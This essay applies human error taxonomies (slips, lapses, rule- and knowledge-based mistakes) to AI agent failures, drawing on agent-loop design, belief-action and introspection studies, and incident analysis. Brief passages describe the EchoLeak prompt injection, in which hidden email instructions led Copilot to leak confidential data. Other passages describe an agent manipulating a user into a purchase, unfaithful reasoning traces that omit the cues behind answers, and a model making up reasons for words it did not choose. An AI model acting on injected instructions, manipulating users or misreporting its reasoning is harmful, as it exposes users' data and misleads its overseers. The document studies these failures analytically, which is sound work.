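# Slips, Mistakes and the Skill-Rule-Knowledge Levels Applied to AI Agent Failures

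## The human error distinctions and how an AI agent works

Human error research is the study of how and why people's actions fail to achieve what they intended. Its basic vocabulary dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when psychologists collected everyday cases of absent-mindedness and engineers studied operators in nuclear control rooms. That work produced two distinctions. The first is between slips, in which a person carries out a sound plan incorrectly, and mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. The second separates three levels of performance, according to whether a person relies on practised skill, stored rules or fresh reasoning. The best-known versions come from James Reason, a British psychologist, and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer. *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* (2021), a review in the journal *Ergonomics*, describes their models as part of the basic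 education of people in safety-critical industries, although the field has since turned towards explaining accidents in terms of whole systems rather than one person's error.

The same vocabulary might also describe the failures of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. When agents fail at a job such as repairing a program, some of the failures look like absent-mindedness and others like bad judgement. How closely they resemble human errors depends on exactly what the human terms mean.

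### Slips

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the American psychologist Donald Norman (1981) defined a slip as performing an action other than the one intended. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 from a personal collection and the rest from sources that included Reason's earlier studies and reports of pilot errors. In one incident, someone meant to put the lid on the sugar bowl but put it on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. In another, a runner who was counting steps answered a woman's "good morning" with "Thirty-three".

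The collection is based on a model of how people carry out skilled actions. Its basic unit is the schema, an organised piece of memory that can direct a stretch of behaviour. An intention is the topmost, or parent, schema, and it activates child schemas for the parts of the action. Each child schema has a level of activation and a set of conditions that trigger it. When the situation matches those conditions well enough, the schema takes effect without further thought. Even a poor match can trigger a highly active schema. This automatic triggering lets a person drive home while talking to a passenger, but it can also set off the wrong schema.

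Norman illustrates this with a trip to the fish shop. The route there is almost the same as the route home, so the driver has to keep one extra schema ready, for a turn at a particular point. If that schema is not active enough when the turn comes up, the driver follows the habitual route and arrives home without fish. In the related capture error, a familiar habit takes over an action that resembles it. For example, a person who had spent some evenings playing cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to jack, queen and king.

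Slips can start at several points in this process. A person may specify the intention too loosely and throw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. A habit or a striking object in view may activate a schema that isn't part of the task. An active schema may fade before the person finishes acting on it. For example, someone may open the refrigerator and then forget why. A schema that is part of the task may also trigger too early, in the wrong order or not at all.

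Norman took the intention as given, so his classification excludes errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. Mode errors are hard to place under this rule. In a mode error, the person misreads the state of a device, for example by typing prose into a text editor that is waiting for commands. The intention suits the situation as the person sees it, and the person carries it out correctly. Norman counts this as a slip, but under the later schemes, a wrong reading followed by the usual response looks much more like a mistake. The distinction matters more here than it did in 1981 because coding agents work on computers, and most of the mode errors in Norman's collection came from people using computers.

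### Lapses and mistakes

Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), sorts errors by intention. If the person did not intend to act at all, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the person has probably made a mistake, though chance can also ruin a good plan.

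A lapse is a failure of memory during execution, in which a person omits a planned step or loses their place. For example, someone goes for a walk to post a letter but leaves it on the hall table. Norman had classed such cases as slips caused by a loss of activation, along with switching on a coffee maker without adding water. Distinguishing lapses from other slips is useful because the remedies differ. A checklist helps a person who forgets steps but does little for one who reaches for the wrong switch.

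A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a plan or judgement unfit for the goal. A traveller who catches the 9.15 as planned, then finds that it does not stop at her town, carried out her plan correctly but chose the wrong train. But Reason observed in his memoir *A Life in Error* that it is not always obvious what a good plan would have been, so people can keep disputing whether there was a mistake at all.

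The act alone does not show whether it was a slip, a mistake or something else. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of a wrong amount in an expenses spreadsheet. The user may have hit the wrong key, which is a slip, or copied correctly from the wrong receipts, which is a mistake. Entering a false figure on purpose to claim more money is a deliberate violation, which is a separate class.

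A missing step is just as ambiguous, because a list of what someone did doesn't show whether they forgot the step or never thought it necessary. James Reason divides the path to an action into forming the plan, storing the intention, executing it and monitoring progress, and an omission can begin at any of these stages.

### Three levels of performance

According to *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), a blog post on the history of these models, Rasmussen worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory and had earlier designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits. He was interested in how skilled operators take in and use information.

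Skill-based performance is practised action that runs with little conscious attention. A cyclist may remember to be careful on a wet road, but does not decide on each movement of the handlebars and could not explain how the balancing works. Rule-based performance means recognising a familiar situation and applying a stored if-then rule, such as changing the bulb if a lamp goes dark. The rule may come from experience, another person's instructions or a cookbook, and people can usually state it. Knowledge-based performance is reasoning from a model of the situation when no stored rule fits. If the new bulb stays dark and the kitchen is dark too, the householder has to think about how the house is wired, guess at the fault and test that guess.

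The boundary between the skill and rule levels is blurred, and it moves with training and attention. A learner driver changes gear by reciting the steps, but a year later can do it while holding a conversation. So a level describes how a particular person does a task, and the same task can be routine for one person but not for another.

Rasmussen also distinguished signals, signs and symbols by how people use what they see. The same gauge can be any of the three. An operator who keeps the needle steady by hand uses its movement as a signal. If the needle enters the red and the operator starts the procedure for that alarm, it is a sign. It is a symbol when the operator uses the reading to work out what must be happening inside the pipes. People find it hard to switch from treating an instrument as the cue for a procedure to reasoning about the plant itself. During the 1979 accident at the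 Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators kept looking for a procedure that fitted, but nobody had written one, as an operator later told Congress.

### How Reason joined the two schemes

Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System, published in 1990, puts slips and lapses at the skill-based level and two kinds of mistake above it. The argument for separating the two kinds of mistake is based partly on a few nuclear incidents. *Human Error* (2012), a set of King Saud University lecture slides on the system, goes through them.

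Some of the incidents are easy to classify as slips or mistakes. At Oyster Creek in 1979, an operator who meant to close two valves made a slip and inadvertently closed two others as well. At Ginna in 1982, the operators made a mistake when they chose to lower the pressure by repeatedly opening and shutting a relief valve, which stuck open on the fourth cycle. Three Mile Island was harder to classify. A relief valve there had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because the panel showed its switch at "closed", which indicated only what they had told the valve to do. They had misjudged the state of the plant, as people do when they make mistakes. But the error also resembled a slip, because they had applied a strong, familiar interpretation where it did not fit. A rule that had always worked gave the wrong answer in an extraordinary situation. Reason used Rasmussen's levels to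 classify such cases as rule-based mistakes, distinct from the knowledge-based mistakes people make when they have no rules left to apply.

The table sets the types side by side. The medical examples are Reason's.

| Level | Error | What guides the action | Usual form of the error | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Slip | Practised routine | A familiar action replaces the intended one | A physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 |
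| Skill-based | Lapse | Practised routine and a stored intention | A step goes missing, comes late or happens twice | A nurse gives a dose late |
| Rule-based | Mistake | Stored if-then rule | A familiar rule meets a case it does not fit | A physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease |
| Knowledge-based | Mistake | Reasoning, corrected by results | Varied and hard to predict | A junior doctor makes no adjustment, not knowing that kidney disease calls for one |

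The junior doctor's case shows that ignorance alone can cause a knowledge-based mistake, without any elaborate theory. Rule-based mistakes also take more than one form. A family doctor who mistakes a feverish child's meningitis for flu during a flu epidemic misapplies a good rule. The technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster followed a bad rule by habitually bending old wires back instead of removing them. A person may also know a good rule but fail to apply it.

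People move from one level to another through attentional checks. Johnson, in *GEMS*, lecture notes from the University of Glasgow, describes a check as asking whether the actions are going to plan and whether the plan will still achieve the outcome. While both answers are yes, the person continues the routine. If either answer is no, there is a problem, and the person moves up to the rule-based level, looks for a familiar pattern and tries the response that goes with it. The person starts to reason from first principles only after repeated attempts bring no satisfactory result. Johnson notes that people put this off because they would rather use a rule, even a wrong one, than make the effort. Once they find something workable, they return to routine. The householder with the dark lamp moved up the levels in this order.

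Slips and lapses therefore happen before a person notices a problem, and mistakes happen afterwards, while the person is trying to solve it. This makes errors at the skill-based level largely failures of monitoring. Sometimes the person doesn't check at all. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to strong habits that intrude in this way. People also make errors when they check at a bad moment. For example, someone interrupted by the telephone may ask "where was I?" and get the answer wrong. They skip a step if they think they were further along than they were, and repeat one if they think they were less far along.

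Reason explains nearly all of this with one principle, under-specification. When something needed for correct performance is missing, whether attention, memory or knowledge, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and appropriate to the context. That response is usually a sensible guess. Errors at the skill-based and rule-based levels therefore take a recognisable form, in which the person usually does what would be right in a more common situation.

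### The agent loop

An AI agent works in a cycle. *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works* (2026), a news article about the coding agent Codex, describes the steps. The agent builds a prompt, the text given to the model, from the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, such as a shell command or a command to read a file. After a tool call, the agent runs the program, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a final answer to the user.

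Before the tool call, many models write a reasoning trace, which is text in which they work out what to do next. The tool's output is called the observation. The trajectory is the full record of the run, containing the reasoning, actions and observations in order, and no record this complete exists for the Welsh bus driver.

The software around the model is called the harness. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* defines it as all the code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their outputs, manages permissions and determines when the loop is done. A tool call is therefore only a request, and Modular's *Agent harnesses* stresses that something else has to carry it out and feed back the result. When an agent does the wrong thing on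 the computer, the fault may lie in what the model requested or in how the harness handled the request.

The harness also controls what goes into the model's prompt. A model by itself retains nothing between queries, so anything it needs to take into account must be in the prompt. The prompt grows with every step, but each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per query, including its own output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls and may exhaust the window. The loop therefore needs a strategy for managing context, which InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) also highlights. If a harness cuts or condenses earlier material, an instruction from the start of the job may be missing when it is needed.

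Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* questions the common assumption that every tool result should pass through the model's context window. Reading everything is slow and costly, and it is unnecessary when one tool's output only has to go to the next tool. However, skipping this step complicates the study of errors, because the model may then act on results it has never read. Anthropic adds that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do unaided, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. An agent's errors therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness may alter them even if the model stays the same.

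### A failing date test

A small programming job can show how the human terms might apply. A company's software calculates each invoice's due date by adding thirty days to the invoice date. An automated test fails because the result is one day early, and the developer tells an agent to fix the problem. The code uses a little-known calendar library that counts the invoice date as day one, which causes the error. A correct fix changes one line in `billing/dates.py`, and the agent should then rerun the tests.

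In one run, the agent finds the cause and identifies the right file and change in its reasoning trace. But in the tool call, it edits `shipping/dates.py`, a file of the same name in another folder. This looks like a slip, similar to the lid on the coffee cup.

In another run, the agent plans to change the line and then rerun the tests. It changes the line correctly. Several long observations follow about other files that use the same function, and the agent then reports that the job is done without having rerun the tests. This would be a lapse, though it does no harm here because the change was correct.

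In a third run, the agent carries out its plan exactly but still fails. Dates in programs are often off by one day, and a common cause is time-zone conversion. The agent recognizes the pattern and applies the usual time-zone fix, but this error doesn't involve time zones. This is a rule-based mistake, the misapplication of a good rule, and it has the same structure as the doctor's diagnosis of flu.

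In the last run, the agent sees that the calendar library is unfamiliar and that no standard fix applies. It reads some of the library's code, concludes that the library leaves out public holidays, and writes a careful correction for holidays. This is a knowledge-based mistake because the correction is based on a false conclusion about how the library works.

These labels are easy to assign because the example states the plan in each case. They are harder to assign when the plan is unknown. An agent that edits the shipping file may have wrongly concluded that the fault was there, which would make the edit a mistake. An agent that never reruns the tests may never have planned to. The time-zone fix could have come from pattern recognition or from reasoning that happened to reach a familiar solution, and the edited file would be identical.

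Human reliability also differs between the levels. King Saud University's slides point out that people make more errors in routine work than in unfamiliar work because they do so much more of it, but that their error rate per opportunity is far lower in routine work. An agent that followed this pattern would open files, make edits and run tests almost without fault, and would fail mostly when a library was new to it. Agents may not follow this pattern. Do their errors sort into slips, lapses and the two kinds of mistake? And are agents, like people, less reliable in new work than in routine work?

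## Whether an agent has an intention that its action can depart from

The labels in the date-test example assume that the agent meant to do something. A critic can object that real agents have no settled intentions, or at least none that an observer can read. Since a slip is an action that departs from what the actor intended, the critic would conclude that no agent error is a slip.

The objection that agents have no intentions is much stronger than the objection that nobody can read their intentions. Agents without intentions cannot slip at all, but if they have intentions that nobody can read, some of their errors may well be slips, even though nobody can tell which.

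Norman defined a slip as an action that departs from an intention, so it is hard to dispute that a slip requires one. Mistakes and lapses also presuppose an intention, so if a critic is right that AI agents have none, agents can't make those errors either. But the definition may require less than the critic assumes. In Norman's model, an intention starts the parts of an action, and something in an agent might do the same without resembling a conscious wish.

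It is disputed whether AI agents have intentions that their actions can depart from. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as people, finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It considers Grindrod's argument that a model's words have meaning because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world to produce them. According to the overview, even if the argument is right, it leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally. For example, an agent could produce a meaningful sentence about an invoice without intending to change the invoice.

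*AI Wellbeing* (2025) looks at agents rather than models alone. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are agents that observe, reflect and plan. The harness specifies how the model processes a plan when the agent decides what to do, and this gives the plan its role in the agent's behaviour. On this view, an agent can have a working equivalent of an intention even if the bare model has none. The argument is most convincing where the harness keeps a plan and returns to it. A coding agent that goes straight from a request to a tool call may have no such equivalent.

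### Four candidates for the intention

An observer can look for a coding agent's intention in four places: the user's request, the plan the agent wrote at the start, the conclusion of its reasoning trace just before the action, and the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a particular piece of information from them.

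The candidates can conflict. Suppose that in the date-test job the agent writes a plan to correct `billing/dates.py`. Twenty steps later, after reading a lot of code, it concludes in its reasoning trace that the calculation is in `shipping/dates.py`, and it edits that file. A probe for the location of the fault still points to the billing file.

| Candidate | Content in this run | Class of the wrong edit |
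|---|---|---|
| User's request | Make the failing test pass | A departure, like every other failure |
| Written plan | Change the line in `billing/dates.py` | Slip |
| Conclusion of the reasoning trace | Change the line in `shipping/dates.py` | Mistake |
| Internal state | The fault is in `billing/dates.py` | Slip |

The user's request is the least useful of these for finding slips. It gives the goal, which an observer needs to recognise a mistake. But it does not distinguish mistakes from slips, because the time-zone fix and the edit to the wrong file both leave the test failing. The request also expresses the user's intention rather than the agent's. A human assistant who misunderstands an instruction and then does exactly what he thinks his employer wants has not slipped, because he did what he intended.

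A written plan is the agent's own, but it goes out of date. Agents revise their ideas as they read new files, often rightly, so a departure from the plan may be a change of mind. The conclusion of the reasoning trace is more recent and usually more specific, but it may not be what produced the action.

The internal state in the table has a different problem, because it is a belief about where the fault lies, not a decision to edit anything. People can know that smoking is harmful and still intend to light a cigarette. Calling the edit a slip based on the probe assumes that the agent would act on what it believes.

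### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an agent acts on what it believes. The agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole map and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It then wrote a reasoning trace and chose left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 200 trajectories and 3,194 decisions.

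The researchers used probes to estimate how probable each possible state was according to the model: where it stood, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from the agent's own choices how much it valued each state, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. With both estimates they could calculate the expected regret of a move, which is the value it loses compared with the best move in each state, averaged over the states the agent might be in. The regret Δ splits exactly into two terms:

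Δ = R + I

R = max over *b* of E[*g*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)]

I = E[max over *b* of *g*(*s*, *b*)] − max over *b* of E[*g*(*s*, *b*)]

Here *a* is the move the agent made, *b* ranges over the four possible moves, and *g*(*s*, *b*) is the inferred value of the place that move *b* leads to from state *s*. E is the average under the estimated belief. R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not making the best single move given its belief. I is the value of perfect information, the extra value it could have gained by knowing its state for certain.

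In a made-up case, an agent is equally likely to be in either of two cells. Going right is worth 10 in the first cell and 2 in the second, while going up is worth 4 in the first and 6 in the second. Going right is the better bet, with an average of 6 against 5, so if the agent goes up, the gap is 1. If it had known which cell it was in, it could have chosen the better action in each and averaged 8, which is 2 more than the best it could average without knowing. Adding this information term of 2 to the gap gives a total regret of 3. A large gap looks more like a slip, because the agent acts against its own estimated beliefs and values, while a large information term suggests a poor grasp of the situation, which is closer to a mistake.

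Okcu and colleagues compared moves they forced the agent to make before any reasoning with the moves it made afterwards. The gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but the information term rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so total regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs were vaguer. The probes recovered the exact position in 34.8 per cent of unfamiliar states before reasoning and in 13.1 per cent afterwards.

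The size of the gap depends on how well the researchers inferred the agent's values, and their value model was not very accurate. With only four moves to choose from, it predicted 29.2 per cent of the agent's moves from new states before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after. A poor value model will assign regret to moves that the agent in fact preferred, so some of the fall in the gap may come from the model fitting better after reasoning. Another result more firmly supports the idea that agents leave information unused. In a separate four-room grid, the researchers used the same activations to predict the optimal moves instead of the agent's own, and accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The activations contained a much clearer ordering of good and bad moves than the agent's behaviour did.

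To find out when the agent settled on a move, the researchers cut off its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions from 95 trajectories and forced a choice each time. They defined the commitment point as the earliest cut after which the preferred move never changed. The median commitment point was 49 per cent of the way through the trace. Before the commitment point, the preference switched six times on average. In 753 decisions the agent also announced its final choice in the text, and in 99.87 per cent of these the preference had already settled, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

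This is evidence against the claim that agents have no settled intention, at least if a stable preference counts as one. It also shows that an observer could easily misread the intention, because the move an agent prefers a quarter of the way through a typical trace might be one it later abandons. The observer can't be sure at the time that the agent has committed, since even when one move had a probability above 90 per cent, the preference later changed in 8.9 per cent of cases.

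At the last cut, the forced choice matched the actual move in every decision. The agent therefore made no slips if its intention is this final preference, but it departed from its intention many times if that intention is the move that best suits its beliefs and values. Both standards come from measurements of the same model.

In the three most slip-like decisions, the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model in a separate run whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered that it was. A person who reads "pull" on a door and pushes makes a similar error. But the three decisions come from a set of 13 that the researchers chose mostly for their failures, and the model may have worked out that the direction was blocked only because they asked.

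An intention should also influence what the agent does. The evidence for this is stronger for the written reasoning than for the internal states. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. The preferred move switched to that choice every time the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when the probability was 95 per cent or more. They also edited activations from which they could read how decided the model was. Pushing these towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than a random push. Other edits might work better, so this doesn't show that the internal states have no influence. Okcu and colleagues use "belief" and "commitment" as names for what they measured, and warn against treating them as evidence of intentionality.

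### Stated decisions in poker

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examines how an agent's reasoning, stated conclusion and action relate. Language models played Texas Hold'em poker against one another in a simulator and wrote their decision on a labelled line before submitting each move. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its decision line in 0.7 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4 per cent, although DeepSeek-Reasoner produced a readable line in only 62 per cent of its responses. If the stated conclusion is treated as the intention, these agents very rarely slipped.

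Wang also shows how a researcher could have reached the opposite result. A simple program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" found contradictions in 26.4 per cent of the Haiku decisions it could read. Nearly all of these apparent slips were measurement errors, because players who think aloud mention several moves before choosing one, and the program often picked the wrong one.

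The conclusions were less reliable than the actions. In another test, the agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot), the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It copied the rule, which required a raise, and then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

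Wang compared the models' decisions with a reference strategy and examined the errors that contained all the necessary information. Haiku had broken its own stated rule in 33.4 per cent of 653 errors, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 8.4 per cent of 466. These violations made up 11.3 per cent of Haiku's fully readable decisions and 3.1 per cent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Most of DeepSeek-Reasoner's other errors came from wrong estimates of its chances.

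Haiku was too cautious in 99.5 per cent of its violations. Bad arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions, so general wariness seems to have overridden the rule. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut violations from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. These violations are better described as mistakes than as slips, because Haiku reached a different decision and carried it out, and Norman's classification of slips leaves out errors of decision. Haiku did in a sense depart from its plan, if the rule was the plan.

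The poker and grid-world results are more consistent than they first appear, because in both, agents almost always carried out the action they had settled on, and the problems arose earlier. But both tests were short. The poker agents wrote their decision immediately before the move, so they had little opportunity to lose track of it. A coding agent may be acting on a plan it wrote hundreds of tool calls ago, so its execution slips and memory lapses could be much more common.

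### Asking the model whether it meant it

Someone who says the wrong word can usually say whether they meant it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models whether they had meant a word, in introspection experiments that Anthropic first reported in 2025. Lindsey gave a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. Researchers call text inserted this way a prefill. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model typically replied that it was an accident.

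Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added the pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. The model now tended to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the matching pattern reduced the rate of disavowals more than a random word's pattern did. Adding the pattern after the supplied word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not only on whether the word looked odd in the conversation.

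This is good evidence that a model can have something like an intention that its output fails to match. It gives only weak support to the idea that anyone can discover the intention by asking, because the model described a word it had not chosen as intentional and gave a false explanation for it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but even they were unreliable. In a separate test of whether a model could notice and name a concept that Lindsey had injected, they succeeded about 20 per cent of the time.

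G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related effect in Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. They asked it to "think of a food" and discuss it. The model had largely settled on a topic before writing its first word, since repeated runs mostly produced the same few foods. The researchers also began some answers for the model, with words such as "Haggis is", and asked whether someone had done so. They then replaced the model's stored record of the user's question with that of a request to describe haggis. In all five subject areas where they tried this, the model largely stopped reporting that someone had begun its answer. In all eight areas where they tested the reverse change, it made the model deny, under at least one setting, that it had written its own answer.

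The follow-up extends the result to another company's model, but it is not fully independent because Lindsey worked on both studies. Its prompts were also very simple. G. and Lindsey say they do not know what happens when an agent's own words alternate with large amounts of tool output, as in a coding job.

Other groups have mostly repeated the test in which a model must notice an injected concept, rather than the one with the supplied word. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) counts at least five groups that took up the question within months, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes successful replications in open models. It is less clear what these successes mean. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open-weight models often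 reported an injection anyway. They may have detected something unusual without observing their own internal states as such. *Introspection or entropy*, which covers 14 open-weight models, traces shifts in their yes-or-no answers to how confident they already were in either answer.

These criticisms matter a lot for claims about self-awareness, but less for slips. A person who puts the lid on the wrong cup has slipped whether or not she notices. To slip, an agent needs a prior state that its action can fail to match, but it doesn't need to be able to observe that state.

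Asking an agent "did you mean that?" works even less well on records of real jobs. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) first tested simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35 per cent of inserted passages that went against its usual preference, and never disowned an unaltered passage. When shown records of coding runs, GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. An agent that disowns a bad edit may be reacting to the failure rather than remembering what it intended.

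### Why reasoning traces are weak evidence of intention

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, but traces are not always faithful. Wang cites 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions. The models acted on the cues but did not mention them in their explanations.

This weakens the inference from an agent's text to its intention, whether or not the text matches the action. Suppose the agent in the date-test job edits the shipping file because that path happened to appear in the last tool output. If its trace gives a plausible argument for editing the shipping file, an observer will call the edit a mistake, although the argument didn't cause it. Now suppose the agent edits the shipping file but its trace names the billing file. An observer will call the edit a slip, but the model may have settled on the shipping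 file early on for a bad reason that it never wrote down, which would make the edit a mistake.

The trace is still worth reading because it can influence an action without fully explaining it. The grid-world agent usually settled on a move before stating it, yet changes to its written reasoning could lead it to a different move. A contradiction between a trace and a tool call is therefore reason to suspect a slip, especially if the agent later corrects the call without changing its stated plan. Agreement between them is weaker evidence of a mistake, because an unfaithful trace may contain a justification for almost anything.

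### Error classes without mental states

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) avoids the question of what an agent really intends. Its framework is for investigators who want to know why an agent caused harm. The framework covers problems in the system, such as poor training data, and in the context, such as malicious instructions on a web page. It also covers what the paper calls cognitive errors, sorted by which of four functions failed. The paper illustrates these functions with a coding assistant adding payments to a web application.

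| Function | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent misses an input or gives it too little attention | It overlooks an existing endpoint and plans a duplicate |
| Understanding | It fails to see what an input means for the task | It doesn't realise that subscriptions require recurring billing |
| Decision-making | It chooses badly among possible actions | It builds its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one |
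| Action execution | It carries out the actions improperly | It leaves out appropriate error handling |

Ezell and colleagues describe cognitive errors as observable flaws in what an agent does. The classes are analytic categories that help investigators form hypotheses and characterise a failure without implying a human-like mental state. An investigator can say that an agent failed at observation much as an engineer can say that a thermostat failed to detect the cold.

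On this reply, investigators can still sort failures, look for patterns and choose where to intervene. An agent that misses error messages may need a harness that displays them more clearly, whatever the agent intended. Investigators can also still use evidence to classify a failure. In the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. According to Ezell and colleagues, Copilot may have failed to distinguish the instructions from a trusted request, or may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They recommend obtaining activity logs and reasoning traces to find out which, though they acknowledge that the traces may be unfaithful.

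Accepting the reply means giving up the definition of a slip as an action that departs from the agent's own plan. Ezell and colleagues measure failure against "the intended task", and their examples include an agent that manipulates a user into buying a product. The relevant intention there is the user's, so an agent that does exactly what it planned can still have committed a cognitive error. The missing error handling could be a lapse or a mistake, depending on what the agent had planned, but the framework puts both under action execution.

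The reply also gives no grounds for applying the explanations of human slips to agents. Human slips have recognisable causes, such as strong habits, and these causes suggest remedies. Because the category assumes nothing about an agent's inner workings, the same causes may not be present. A checklist might help an agent that omits steps, but someone would have to test it on agents first. A researcher who counts failures of action execution can report them as slips only after also recording what the agent had planned and which of the four candidates supplied the plan.

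## Execution slips and memory lapses in agents

In 2025 a programmer posted part of a coding agent's log in a Hacker News thread, which is reproduced on the site frontpage. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, wrote that it would remove an unused function. It searched for the function, deleted the whole file that contained it, wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and immediately began restoring the file. This is unusually strong evidence of a slip, because the agent's stated aim was sound, its action departed from that aim, and it set about correcting the error without changing the aim.

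Most errors that look like slips come with much less evidence that the plan was sound. The table lists five possible slips, each with the evidence that would show a sound plan and another cause that could leave the same trace.

| Apparent slip | Evidence that the plan was sound | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | The reasoning names the right tool and arguments, and a later call changes only the form | Software between the model and the tool garbled the call |
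| Right tool, wrong argument | The reasoning states the right value just before the call | The agent believed the wrong value |
| Edit to the wrong file or place | The reasoning identifies the right place, and the agent later moves the edit there without learning anything new | The edit tool matched a different passage |
| Misplaced click | The agent names the right target and describes its position correctly | The agent misread the screen |
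| Miscopied value | The right value is in the prompt, and the agent points to it as the source | The source changed after the agent read it |

### How a tool call is generated and parsed

A language model writes a tool call the way it writes prose, one token at a time. For each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually a likely one. The call is text in an agreed format, most often JSON, a notation that pairs names with values. In the date-test job, it might name the tool `edit_file` and give a path, the old text and the new text. A parser finds the call in the model's output and separates the tool's name from its arguments. The harness then checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts, their types and which ones it requires. If the call fits, the harness runs the tool. Otherwise it normally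 sends the model an error message.

An anonymous user's *Incident Report* on Google's developer forum describes a fault in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. During a long job, the agent's reasoning listed every argument the tool needed, but the call that followed left some out. In one example, the agent called the shell tool without a command. The harness returned an error, the agent acknowledged it and planned a fix, and the next call had the same fault. The plan appears to have been sound each time, so these look like slips, although a person who has just been told she pressed the wrong key seldom presses it again right away.

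A faulty parser could leave the same log. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents by reviewing their trajectories, includes 21 reviews of tool use by the model Kimi K2.6. Twenty reported arguments that the tools could not parse, and 17 described the same error, an extra layer wrapped around the arguments. According to 15 of them, the agent kept sending nearly identical calls after the error messages had named the missing fields. *AgentLens* attributes the pattern to a bug in the tool parser at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The calls look like those of a model that can't follow simple instructions, and an observer needs the model's raw output to tell a slip from a bug of this kind.

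Developers can prevent most malformed calls through constrained decoding. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a call that fits the schema, and it rules out all others. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the software picks from a new distribution:

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), with the sum over all *u* in *A*, if *t* is in *A*

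*p*′(*t*) = 0 otherwise

Suppose a tool requires an invoice number that the agent does not know. The model assigns a probability of 0.7 to starting the word "unknown", 0.2 to the digit 4 and 0.1 to the digit 7. The schema allows only digits, so their probabilities rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The call then goes through with an invented invoice number, whereas without the constraint it would probably have failed with an error message.

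A schema also describes only the form of a call, so `shipping/dates.py` is as valid a path as `billing/dates.py`. A stricter schema could list the files that exist, which would exclude misspelt paths but still allow the wrong file.

### Wrong arguments

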